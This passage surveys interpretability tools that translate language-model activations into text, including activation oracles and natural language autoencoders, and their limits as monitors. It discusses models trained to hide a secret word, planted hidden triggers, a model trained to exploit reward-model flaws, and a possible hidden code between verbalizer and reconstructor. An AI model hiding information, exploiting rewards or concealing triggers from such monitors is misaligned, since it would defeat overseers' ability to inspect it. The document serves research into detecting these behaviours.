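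It is still uncertain whether an oracle gets more from activations than a model could get from the text alone. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model the same way but gave it all the text up to the chosen point instead of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. This was a single run, which they don't consider strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle could still show whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, but reading the text would work about as well for monitoring a model. On narrow tasks, their oracles often matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. But when the task was to explain why a model was about to change its mind, even the original oracle scored higher than a text-only model, provided it received the last 50 activations instead of one.

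A wrong or missing answer is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between information present in an activation and information an oracle can put into words. An oracle built from a model trained to keep a word secret rarely recovers that word from the model's activations. It seems to acquire a blind spot for the concept an investigator would be looking for.

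### How the question shapes the answer

The wording of a prompt can determine whether a verbalizer's output contains any information about the activations. For *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026), researchers averaged a model's activations over a scientific document and inserted the result into a prompt. The model's output described the document as empty when the prompt was a question about its topic, but contained information about the topic when the prompt introduced a scientific abstract for the model to continue.

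Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built from Qwen often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, whatever their content. On a test of whether a response was *sycophantic*, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear, the original oracle was right half the time, no better than chance. But the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" contained useful information that its answers left out. In randomly chosen pairs of one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic response, the oracle leaned more towards "Yes" for the sycophantic one 83 per cent of the time.

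Questions can also suggest an answer, as an interviewer's questions may have done for the people with Hurlburt's beeper. In the experiment with incomplete puzzles, the oracle reported missing information 59 per cent of the time when nothing was missing, and when something was, it never correctly identified the missing information. While the target was working out how many ways plates could be arranged in a circle, Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle whether the target was considering alternatives. The oracle replied that the target was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA", a stock exercise in the same kind of mathematics. The oracle probably got the general subject from the activations and the idea of alternatives from the question, then filled in the rest with a familiar example.

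A list of possible answers reveals even more. Given four options for why a model was changing course, the oracle chose correctly in 66 per cent of 15 cases. A model given only the options and the few words at that point, such as "Wait", chose correctly in 47 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random choice. The options and those few words therefore accounted for about half of the oracle's advantage over chance.

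Asking the same question repeatedly can catch some guesses. In the secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of the cases remained. Repetition can't catch errors that the verbalizer makes every time. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle which number the target was about to produce, it kept answering "10" or "12", although the true answers ranged from −8,369 to 2,408.

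### Verbalizers for other models

Most verbalizers read activations from a copy of themselves, which makes it hard to separate their knowledge from the target's. A verbalizer from another model family would be a useful check, but different models arrange their activations differently. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral verbalizer on Llama's activations, it scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six standard tasks. *Patchscopes* had obtained better descriptions by inserting activations from a smaller Vicuna model into a larger one, but those models belong to the same family.

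*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) shares one verbalizer among different model families. For each target model and layer, researchers train a small adapter that converts activations into vectors the verbalizer can process like words. Adding a new target requires training only a new adapter. The shared verbalizer was competitive with strong methods in which models explain their own activations. Switching off parts of the system showed that the adapter supplied the factual content, while training the verbalizer mainly improved how it carried out the task. This is encouraging, but a verbalizer that receives a name through an adapter can still answer using what it learned about that name in its own training.

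Gurnee and colleagues, who developed the J-lens, also developed another recent method, Oracle Lens. According to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), Oracle Lens trains a verbalizer to describe an activation in multi-token phrases, so it can express concepts that the J-lens misses because they have no one-token name.

### Writing an example instead of a description

A customer who can't name a shade can still send the shop a sample. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, do something similar with activations. Their model takes a vector and writes a passage that should produce a similar vector in the target. Anyone can check the result by running the target on the passage. The score is

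s(v, x) = maximum over t of cos(v, hₜ(x))

Here v is the original vector, x is the passage, and hₜ(x) is the target's activation at token t. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The team first trained the model on pairs of vectors and texts, then rewarded it for passages with high scores. The second stage doesn't require a human or machine to explain what a vector means.

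On activations from Qwen3.6 27B, after subtracting the average activation, a single passage from the translating model reached a cosine of 0.80 on average, and the best of 64 reached 0.87. The best match in a collection of 10 million tokens reached 0.60. Natural language autoencoders train a verbalizer to describe an activation so that another model can reconstruct it from the description. They reached between 0.64 and 0.74, but this comparison is somewhat uneven because a description of an activation isn't meant to produce the same activation.

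The team also tested the methods on vectors built to represent known concepts. For each method, a language model read eight texts and tried to choose the right concept from ten. It chose correctly for 95.8 per cent of 334 concepts with passages from the new model, 92.8 per cent with autoencoder descriptions, and 85.3 per cent with the J-lens. The difference between the first two is small enough to be chance. These vectors did not come from an original input, so the new model could not have succeeded by reconstructing one.

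De Schamphelaere and colleagues argue that an example can convey a concept even when the verbalizer has no word for it. But the reader has to work out which feature of the example matters. A passage about a violin recital in Oslo might match a vector because of the violin, the city or the writing style, and a high cosine similarity doesn't show which.

The translation can also lose precise details. The team planted hidden triggers in a model and gave the passage-writing model the vectors that detect them. At best, 69 per cent of its passages named the trigger when it was a word such as "Norway", but none did when it was a three-digit code.

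## Natural language autoencoders and the test by reconstruction

LatentQA and the activation oracles were trained on questions with known answers. Researchers had to get those answers from somewhere other than the activation, because nobody has a list of what an activation contains. Such training can cover only what researchers think to ask and can find out by other means. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need known answers. Researchers train its verbalizer to describe an activation, and judge the description by whether another model can rebuild the activation from it.

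Suppose a woman describes a photograph of a face over the telephone, and an artist who has never seen it draws the face. Anyone can judge her description without a theory of what a good one includes, by measuring how much the drawing differs from the photograph, and the two can practise until the drawings improve. Anthropic gives much the same reason for the method: researchers can't check directly whether an explanation is accurate, so they count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. But an inaccurate explanation can also lead to an accurate reconstruction. If the woman and the artist agreed that "green eyes" meant a scar on the chin, the drawings would get better while her descriptions became false.

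### From an activation to text and back

An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle stage. This stage is usually a short vector, but in the natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, it is a text of fewer than 500 tokens. An NLA uses three copies of one language model. The target stays fixed, while the other two, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, are trained.

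The researchers run ordinary text through the target and save its activations from one layer, which is two-thirds of the way through the model in their main tests on Claude models. They rescale each activation h to length 1, so an NLA, like an activation oracle, discards the original length.

The verbalizer's prompt casts it as a researcher investigating activation vectors and asks for a description in a few short snippets. The software replaces the vector of one placeholder token in the prompt with the activation, multiplied by a constant. For open models this constant is large enough to make the inserted vector much longer than a typical word's vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the extra length lets it pass through the early layers almost unchanged, until it reaches layers whose weights suit an activation of that kind. The verbalizer then writes an explanation, z, sampling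 each token from its predicted probabilities.

The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. For Gemma 3 27B, the verbalizer has 27 billion weights and the reconstructor 19 billion, according to the list of released models by kitft, in *NLA Models*. It processes the explanation inside a short prompt that asks for a summary. If a is its activation at the last token, the reconstruction is

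ĥ = Ra + b

Training sets the matrix R and the vector b. This kind of function, which multiplies its input by a matrix and then adds a fixed vector, is called an *affine map*.

The reconstructor receives no information about the activation except the explanation, so the data processing inequality applies. If the reconstruction is better than a guess, the text must contain information about the activation, though a person reading the text may not be able to find it.

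### Measuring the reconstruction

Training tries to minimize the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = average of |h − ĥ|²

To compute |h − ĥ|², one subtracts the vectors entry by entry, squares the differences and adds them up. The average runs over many activations and over the different explanations that the verbalizer might write for each. The size of L means little by itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the error from guessing the average activation, h̄, every time. The result is the fraction of variance explained:

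FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Suppose every activation has length 1 and their average has length 0.6. Guessing the average every time then gives a mean squared distance of 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. Suppose also that each reconstruction has length 1 and a cosine of 0.92 with its original. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 × (1 − cosine), here 0.16, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.16/0.64, or 0.75. In this example, a cosine of 0.92 and an FVE of 0.75 describe the same reconstructions, though the cosine may sound much better.

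FVE also depends on the choice of baseline. According to the notes to *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, an independent NLA for a Gemma 4 model, a different baseline would raise its FVE by about 10 percentage points. Figures from separate projects are therefore hard to compare.

### One training step

Each step begins with a batch of activations. Suppose one comes from a model that has just processed the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", up to the line break. The verbalizer writes several explanations of this activation, and the reconstructor turns each one back into a vector. The table shows how well the reconstruction might work for four explanations, using invented texts and numbers.

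| Explanation | Squared error | Compared with the average of 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| A comic couplet about to rhyme on "rabbit" | 0.16 | 0.08 better |
| A children's verse about an animal | 0.22 | 0.02 better |
| A humorous poem | 0.26 | 0.02 worse |
| A recipe with carrots | 0.32 | 0.08 worse |

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The correct output, h, is known, so the training software can use calculus to find which way to move each weight to bring ĥ closer to h. It then moves each weight a small step that way.

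This doesn't work for the verbalizer, because its weights affect the error through its choice of words, and "recipe" can't be shifted a hundredth of the way towards "couplet". The verbalizer is instead trained by *reinforcement learning*, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. The basic reward is the negative squared error. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use GRPO, which compares explanations of the same activation with one another. In the example, the tokens of the first two explanations become more likely and those of the last two less likely. The verbalizer isn't penalized when an activation is hard to describe, because the difficulty is the same for all the explanations being compared.

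The verbalizer and the reconstructor are updated in parallel, and within each step the verbalizer's reward is computed with the reconstructor held fixed. But over thousands of steps each model adapts to the other, so they could develop a code that only they understand.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adjust the reward in two ways. They use the negative logarithm of the error, originally because Gemma 3 27B has a few activations of enormous length that produced enormous errors. Rescaling the activations has since removed that problem, and in informal trials without the logarithm, training was slower but the explanations were noticeably better written at the same FVE. The other adjustment is a penalty for drifting from readable text:

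β × KL(verbalizer now ‖ verbalizer at the start)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities have moved from those it had at the start of reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A string of gibberish that the starting version would almost never have written incurs a large penalty, even if the reconstructor can use it.

### Why Claude writes the first explanations

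The penalty helps only if the starting version already writes readable descriptions. A plain copy of the target model writes nonsense when given an activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5 (a *warm start*).

They cut passages off at random points and save the target's activation at the last token. They give Claude the passage, but not the activation, and ask for the four or five features a language model would rely on most to predict the next words, emphasizing what the model must be "thinking about" where the passage ends. In one example, an account of a purge at a Korean court breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude writes that the name of the dynasty, Joseon, has to be completed, that the text is a formal historical chronicle, and that the story is moving on to a cabinet meeting. The verbalizer is then trained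 to produce this description from the activation, and the reconstructor is trained to produce the activation from the description.

Claude's summaries are guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They hoped to limit these biases by using mainly ordinary text, where Claude has no assistant's personality to speculate about, but they did not study this carefully. Claude writes its summaries as short paragraphs with bold headings, and the verbalizers keep that style throughout training. Similarly, when an explanation discusses what the model expects next, it does so partly because Claude was told to write about expectations.

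In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The loss does not measure whether a person can understand the explanations, so good reconstruction is no reason to expect readable ones. The explanations are readable because training starts with readable text and the penalty keeps the verbalizer close to it.

### What the training achieves

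After the warm start, the FVE is typically between 0.3 and 0.4. It then rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. The NLAs in the paper finish between 0.6 and 0.8, which means the text doesn't recover 20 to 40 per cent of the variance. Other NLAs have reached similar values. The open NLA for Qwen2.5 7B scores 0.752 on its training texts, according to kitft in *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder reports that an independent NLA for the larger Qwen3.6 27B started reinforcement learning at 0.53 and levelled off at about 0.78 after 800 steps.

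A higher FVE means that the reconstructor recovers the activations more accurately. To find out whether readers also learn more from the explanations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five prediction tasks with known answers. Scores rose during training on all five for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but some gains were small. On a classification task, the Opus NLA improved only from 83 to 86 per cent, so most of its accuracy came from the warm start. The score may have stopped there because the activations at that layer lack the remaining information, because the test is noisy, or because even a perfect verbalizer would struggle to put the information into words.

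These tasks compare one stage of training with another. A language model given the whole input text would probably do well on all of them, so they don't show that the explanations contain privileged information. The FVE also doesn't reliably rank NLAs for different models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three throughout, but it did best on four of the five tasks.

If reconstruction teaches a verbalizer to read activations in general, it should also help the verbalizer answer questions about them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the Opus verbalizer from four points in training on the LatentQA questions. All four beat a copy of Opus 4.6 with no earlier training on activations. But longer reinforcement learning didn't steadily improve results, and the version from right after the warm start sometimes beat later ones. Training a model to reproduce the tokens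 before an activation often worked about as well and took less compute.

The reconstructor also lets a researcher edit an explanation, turn the edited text into an activation and see what changes in the target, a test that a verbalizer alone does not allow. For the carrot couplet, the explanation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit before Opus 4.6 had written the second line. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and carrots to cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the target's activation. With strong enough steering, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

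The steering worked only about half the time and produced odd phrases such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edited text mentioned mice repeatedly, so the added vector may have made the word "mouse" more likely regardless of what the model had planned. When the team instead replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 behaved as before. The same replacement reliably produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier work had located the model's planning.

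Training and using an NLA both take a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 graphics processors each, or nearly 600 processor-hours, to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The trained NLA generates about 500 tokens of explanation per activation, so explaining one activation for each token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical to read in full.

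### Looking for a hidden code

The verbalizer and the reconstructor could raise the FVE by developing a code in which, for example, the order of the snippets or the choice between "big" and "large" carries information. Hiding a message inside innocent-looking text is called *steganography*. To look for it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered finished explanations and gave them to the reconstructor. Shuffling the snippets would destroy a code based on their order, and translation would destroy one based on the choice of English words.

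Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their snippets or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the gap did not widen during training. Rewriting the text to make it coherent by removing contradictory claims, or summarizing it in two or three sentences, lowered the FVE more, possibly by a growing amount late in training. Both changes remove content, so we would expect them to lower the FVE even if the explanations contained no hidden code.

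The results are strong evidence against a code in wording or order, but weaker evidence against one carried by the meaning itself. If the pair came to use "a Korean king" for any royal chronicle, a French translation would still mention the king, and the reconstructor would perform as well as before. An explanation can therefore pass this test and still contain false statements. The writing also got steadily worse during training, because the reward does not depend on its quality. In an online discussion of the paper, Kantamneni, one of its lead authors, thought it was reasonable to try including such alterations to the text in training to prevent a code from forming.

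The verbalizer could also take a shortcut by writing out the passage that the target had read. The reconstructor could then process the passage and arrive at nearly the same activation. The explanations sometimes quote the input word for word. The team trained on activations from passages longer than an explanation can be, so the verbalizer can't copy everything, but it could still improve the reconstruction by guessing the last few sentences of the passage.

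### Sparse autoencoders

Before NLAs, researchers often used *sparse autoencoders* to find out what activations contain without deciding in advance what to look for. These also learn by reconstruction, but their middle stage is a list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

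Each f is a feature, and nearly all of the amounts c are zero. A person or a language model then has to work out what each feature means, usually by reading the texts in which it is strongest. An NLA skips this step and isn't limited to a fixed dictionary, so it can describe a combination that no single feature covers. However, the parts of its explanation don't clearly correspond to parts of the activation. Its verbalizer is also a complete language model that can add its own inferences, while a sparse autoencoder's simple arithmetic leaves little room for invention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the two methods mostly agreed, although the explanations were often more specific than the features. Johnny Lin and David Chanin of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, combined the methods by giving feature vectors to Gemma's verbalizer. They sometimes got passable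 labels, though they call the trial "super unscientific" and don't know why it works.

### Chalnev's version and the Consistency Lens

Several people had the idea of a round trip through text. In 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design, which they called a Consistency Lens. Roger later advised the Anthropic team. Slava Chalnev independently built a working version, described in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. Cycle consistency means that a round trip should end roughly where it began. Chalnev's example is translating from one language to another and back.

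Chalnev used activations from the middle of Qwen3 8B and texts of 128 tokens. His warm start used about 50,000 examples, which mixed LatentQA questions with exercises in predicting nearby tokens, so he didn't need another model to generate guesses about the target's internal state. He then ran 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, again with a penalty for drifting from normal text. The reconstructions reached a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals. When he compared each one with a pool of 1,000 activations, the closest match was the original 95.7 per cent of the time.

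He takes that figure as a sign that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good. For a text in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the verbalizer wrote about Sarah giving away marbles, keeping the structure of the event but replacing the people and objects. Such a description is still accurate enough to distinguish one activation from 999 others, which mostly come from quite different texts. On all six of his yes-or-no tasks, probes did better than a language model working from the verbalizer's descriptions. In judging whether a text was positive, for example, a probe given the last token's activation was 88.5 per cent accurate, while the language model was 72.5 per cent accurate.

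Chalnev is more pessimistic about the training objective than the Anthropic team. He thinks it rewards any text that puts the reconstructor into a similar state, and that the easiest way to produce such text is to guess the original passage. He suggests that the warm start may determine what the verbalizer learns to do, because later training will reinforce whichever approach it starts with, description or guessing. His own warm start included practice at guessing nearby tokens, which may explain some of the difference between his results and Anthropic's.

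### Describing the difference between two models

People who fine-tune a model often want to know what the new training changed. One approach is to run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and subtract one activation from the other:

Δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, October 2026) reports what happens when a verbalizer receives a difference between activations, Δ, instead of an ordinary activation. The team used the released NLAs for four open models. These NLAs had not been trained on differences, so the team first tested whether subtracting one vector from another removes anything from the description.

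One experiment used analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", adding the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracting the one for "man". Across about 30,000 combinations, the description of the resulting vector included the missing fourth word 80 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and almost never included the subtracted word. Some answers could have come from the third word alone, as "Baghdad" suggests "Iraq". But when the third word's own description didn't include the answer, the description of the combined vector still did 77 to 82 per cent of the time.

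The NLA also has to work on activations from a model it wasn't trained on. For each original model, the team tested this on 20 fine-tuned versions that each conceal a secret word. The table gives the average change in FVE from the original to the fine-tuned models.

| Original model | Neutral prompts | Prompts asking for the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.05 | −0.02 |
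| Gemma 3 27B | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.08 | −0.31 |

So a light fine-tune doesn't usually require a new NLA, which saves most of the compute. Llama's results show that this isn't guaranteed, and the old NLA was useless on a version of Qwen that had extensive further training on computer code.

The descriptions of the differences named the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models, even though the prompts were unrelated to it. The word appeared most often at tokens that come before the user's message, such as those in the fixed system prompt. Activations there are the same whatever the user writes, so an investigator may be able to find the secret without designing a clever question or having the model generate any tokens. However, some apparent successes were uninformative, because the verbalizers mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for nearly every model, including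 those with other secrets.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then continued the training on differences, adding a bonus to the reward whenever an explanation contained the right word. They tested the result on seven models whose secrets were not used in the training. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of explanations naming the secret rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent, while mentions of the other models' secrets mostly stayed below 2 per cent. For Gemma 3 12B, it rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent. This version loses some of the advantage of reconstruction because the bonus requires a known answer.

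The method did less well when the change was a broad tendency instead of a single word. The team tested it on three versions of Qwen2.5 7B that had been trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, which made them harmful more generally. An AI agent read each method's output and tried to say what the training had been for, and its answers were graded from 1 to 5. With NLA descriptions it averaged 2.67, compared with 3.18 for an activation oracle and 3.55 for a method that combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering. An agent that could only send the models five prompts averaged 1.80. The NLA's descriptions typically opened with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog-style article, and the agent took these recurring labels for the main finding. The descriptions mentioned the subject of the bad advice only in passing, if at all.

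## What the sentence leaves out of a model's activation

An explanation's length is limited, and training favours the words that most improve the reconstruction. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6 to 0.8, so they missed 20 to 40 per cent of the variance. That figure doesn't show how much the missing part matters.

### Why variance is a poor measure of importance

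The J-space held only a small part of the variance of a typical concept vector, but swapping that part had most of the effect on the model's answers. A reconstruction with a high FVE can therefore miss something important. Suppose a model's activations have a total variance of 1,000 units, and 999 of them reflect the topic, the style and the latest word of the text. The remaining unit lies along a direction that determines whether the model will tell the user the truth. A reconstruction that missed only this direction would have an FVE of 0.999. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 misses 300 units, and the score doesn't show whether the important one is among them. Conversely, missing a high-variance direction that later layers use little lowers the FVE but loses little of importance.

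Information can also be easy to read from an activation yet contribute almost nothing to its variance. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Decodability* with an *encoding probe*. An ordinary probe predicts a property, such as who is speaking, from an activation, while an encoding probe uses linear regression to rebuild the activation from a list of properties. The researchers then remove one group of properties from the list, refit the probe and measure how much more variance goes unexplained. The increase is what that group contributes beyond all the others.

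They tried this on versions of wav2vec2, a model that processes recorded speech. In the basic version, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, but removing the speech sounds from the list damaged the reconstruction more than removing the speaker did. In a version trained further to recognize speakers, ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds from the top layers, but the sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. An explanation of those layers could therefore omit the speech sounds with almost no loss in FVE.

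An encoding probe and an NLA both rebuild activations from something a person can understand, which is a list of properties for the probe and a written explanation for the NLA. Researchers know what each property on the list contributes, which is hard to establish for each sentence of an explanation. But the probe can't reveal properties they didn't think to list. Its rankings also depend on how detailed the data for each property are, and it doesn't show whether the model uses a property.

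### A bit budget for one explanation

We can estimate how much an explanation could carry at most. The calculation below is an illustration, not a measurement. An activation from Qwen2.5 7B consists of 3,584 numbers, according to *NLA Activation Reconstructor*, the notes to an independent reconstructor for this model. The model's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so a token carries at most log₂ 152,000, or 17.2 bits. With a limit of 150 tokens, an explanation carries at most

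150 × 17.2 ≈ 2,600 bits

A text would reach this limit only if it used every token equally often and in no predictable order, which would make it gibberish. Fluent English is more predictable, so it carries far less information. If each token were as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely options, 150 tokens would carry about 500 bits.

Now suppose that the 3,584 numbers were independent of one another, equally variable and normally distributed (a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution). To describe one such number so that only a fraction D of its variance remains unexplained takes at least

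½ × log₂(1/D) bits

Recovering 70 per cent of the variance means that D is 0.3, which requires 0.87 bits per number, or about 3,100 bits for the whole activation. A text of 150 tokens couldn't carry that much, even if it didn't have to be readable. Yet the released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B recovers slightly more than 70 per cent with more or less readable text.

The activations must therefore be far more structured than the calculation assumed. Suppose that 200 directions share 90 per cent of the variance equally, and the other 3,384 share the remaining 10 per cent. An explanation could then reach an FVE of 0.7 by describing only the 200 directions, which would take about 220 bits, few enough to fit in fluent English. It would contain nothing about the other 3,384 directions, any of which might affect what the model does.

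An experiment on a related model, Qwen3 8B, supports this inference. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the target's input text instead of an explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents. Twelve tokens carry at most about 200 bits, so a small amount of information can recover most of the variance. The reconstructor has an advantage because it starts as a copy of part of the target and can repeat much of the target's computation on those tokens. An FVE of 0.64 may therefore reflect little more than the last dozen tokens.

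### Which parts of an explanation do the work

The explanations also emphasize recent words. *Some observations about NLA explanations* examines explanations generated for 40,000 activations from Gemma 3 12B, half from ordinary text and half from chats. Nearly all began with the kind of document, then quoted and discussed some of the surrounding text, and ended with the last token and what might follow it. Deleting the first two parts increased the reconstruction error only a little, while deleting the part about the last token increased it much more.

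This pattern may not hold everywhere. *NLA thought anchors*, which compares activations that led to correct and incorrect answers, reports that the first sentence of the explanation matters most for reconstruction.

In the Gemma data, activations at whole words were easy to rebuild, but those at spaces and punctuation marks were hard. After the word "rhythmic", a model is probably representing something to do with rhythm, but a space can follow almost anything. Chalnev noticed in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* that descriptions of activations at full stops often summarized the preceding sentence, while most other descriptions reflected only the nearest words. If models do store summaries at full stops, explanations may lose the most information at the activations that cover the most text.

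Longer training doesn't necessarily restore the missing content. Bazzani and Mossing tested their NLAs at intervals during reinforcement learning, and all the scores rose in the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations became worse at indicating when a book was written and at naming a plausible method for a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction, as measured by FVE, kept improving. The researchers suggest that details more helpful for reconstruction may have displaced this information.

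### What a probe reads and the text omits

Researchers can check whether the missing information was in the activation by training a probe on it. In all six of Chalnev's yes-or-no tasks, probes were more accurate than a language model working from descriptions of up to 128 tokens, but the margins varied widely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the activation at the last token of each text. Guessing would give about 50.

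| Task | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | 88.5 | 72.5 |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0 | 61.3 |
| Whether a news story is about sport | 94.2 | 91.5 |
| Past tense or not | 97.5 | 94.5 |
| Singular or plural | 96.2 | 88.5 |
| Language of the text | 99.5 | 50.7 |

The descriptions were nearly as good as the probes for identifying sport and tense, but useless for identifying the text's language. Chalnev had trained the verbalizer only on English text, and when he added other languages, its score for identifying the language rose to 78.5 per cent. This omission came from the verbalizer's training, so it doesn't show that a text's language is hard to describe in a sentence.

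The comparison favours the probes, because each one learned to answer a single question from labelled examples. The verbalizer generated its description without access to the question. Chalnev concludes that someone who knows the question in advance should train a probe. The descriptions are more useful to people who don't yet know what to ask.

His arithmetic test shows the loss more directly. He gave the model problems such as "4 * 7 =" and took the activation just before the answer. For 50 problems with two-digit answers, the verbalizer's description never contained the full answer and had the right first digit in 52 per cent of cases. Some of those matches must have been luck, because the verbalizer mostly wrote numbers such as 10, 12 and 15 whatever the problem. A linear probe on the same activations identified the first digit every time.

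Even so, the model may not use the information that a probe can read and an explanation omits. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break activations into features, then ranked the features by how heavily a probe weighted them and by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two rankings overlapped only weakly. Removing features that ranked high on both changed the model's answers much more often than removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour.

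### The vector's length and the other layers

Some information, such as the vector's length, never reaches the verbalizer. NLA training discards length by construction, as Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Blasi Núñez and colleagues report that lengths vary considerably between models, positions in a text and fine-tuned versions of a model.

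The length can affect later computation. In a language model, each layer adds its output to the activation it receives. The same addition changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one, so long activations are harder for later layers to change. The length is a single number, so researchers could restore it by reporting it next to the explanation, which would add only a few bits.

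The other layers are a bigger omission. An ordinary NLA reads only one layer, and Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this leaves out the information at all other depths. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training. An NLA for a layer just before the midpoint produced explanations that mentioned reward-model bias. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the particular biases that the model was exploiting but not reward-model bias itself, so someone who read only that layer would have missed the idea that connected those biases.

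Bazzani and Mossing found a similar effect in models trained to keep a word secret. They trained their basic NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3 8B, but for six of the secret words, it named the word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer. They then built a version that receives activations from 28 layers at once. This version did better than the basic NLA on those six models, and about as well or better on the other tests.

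However, the new version still has to rebuild only layer 24. If a detail from layer 12 doesn't help with that, training doesn't reward the verbalizer for mentioning it. Making the NLA rebuild five layers brought no clear benefit, so the problem may need a different solution.

### How a representation is arranged and how a computation runs

An explanation describes what one activation represents, but a model also depends on how its representations relate to one another. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week around a circle, so that it can find the day three days after Friday by moving along the circle. The reconstructor might be able to rebuild the activation from the explanation "Friday" because it has already learned where Friday belongs, but a reader wouldn't learn about the circle from that explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs can't currently show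 the geometry of representations, how representations combine across layers, or what algorithms a model carries out.

A related experiment, *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, May 2026), shows how a translation can convey a task without conveying the method. A *soft prompt* is a short series of vectors that takes the place of written instructions. Training adjusts the vectors until the model performs a task well, and the result usually doesn't correspond to readable words. The researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to turn soft prompts into descriptions, using 539 tasks with known instructions.

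They then tested the descriptions as instructions on new tasks. For each task, they generated ten descriptions and chose the one that worked best on the training examples. They scored the model's output from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct output. The soft prompts averaged about 0.7 and the descriptions 0.22, so the descriptions kept about 32 per cent of the soft prompts' performance. An earlier method based on Patchscopes kept 13 per cent.

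The original instructions, written by people, did only slightly better than the translator's descriptions, so most of the missing 68 per cent comes from the difference between any short statement of the task and whatever the soft prompt has learned about doing it. The translator might correctly write that the task is to label reviews as positive or negative, but not which features of a review the model should use. Kongsomjit and colleagues explain that the descriptions in its training data state what each task is but never how to solve it. They propose training it on tasks made up of smaller known tasks, so that it could learn to list the steps.

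NLAs sometimes do mention a method. When Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3 8B answer mathematics problems without writing out any steps, some explanations contained phrases such as "using Vieta's formula". A language model then judged whether the method was plausible for that problem and that answer. This is limited evidence, because a verbalizer that recovered the subject of the problem could guess a standard method. Naming a formula also doesn't show whether or how the model used it.

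### What a model may be unable to put into words

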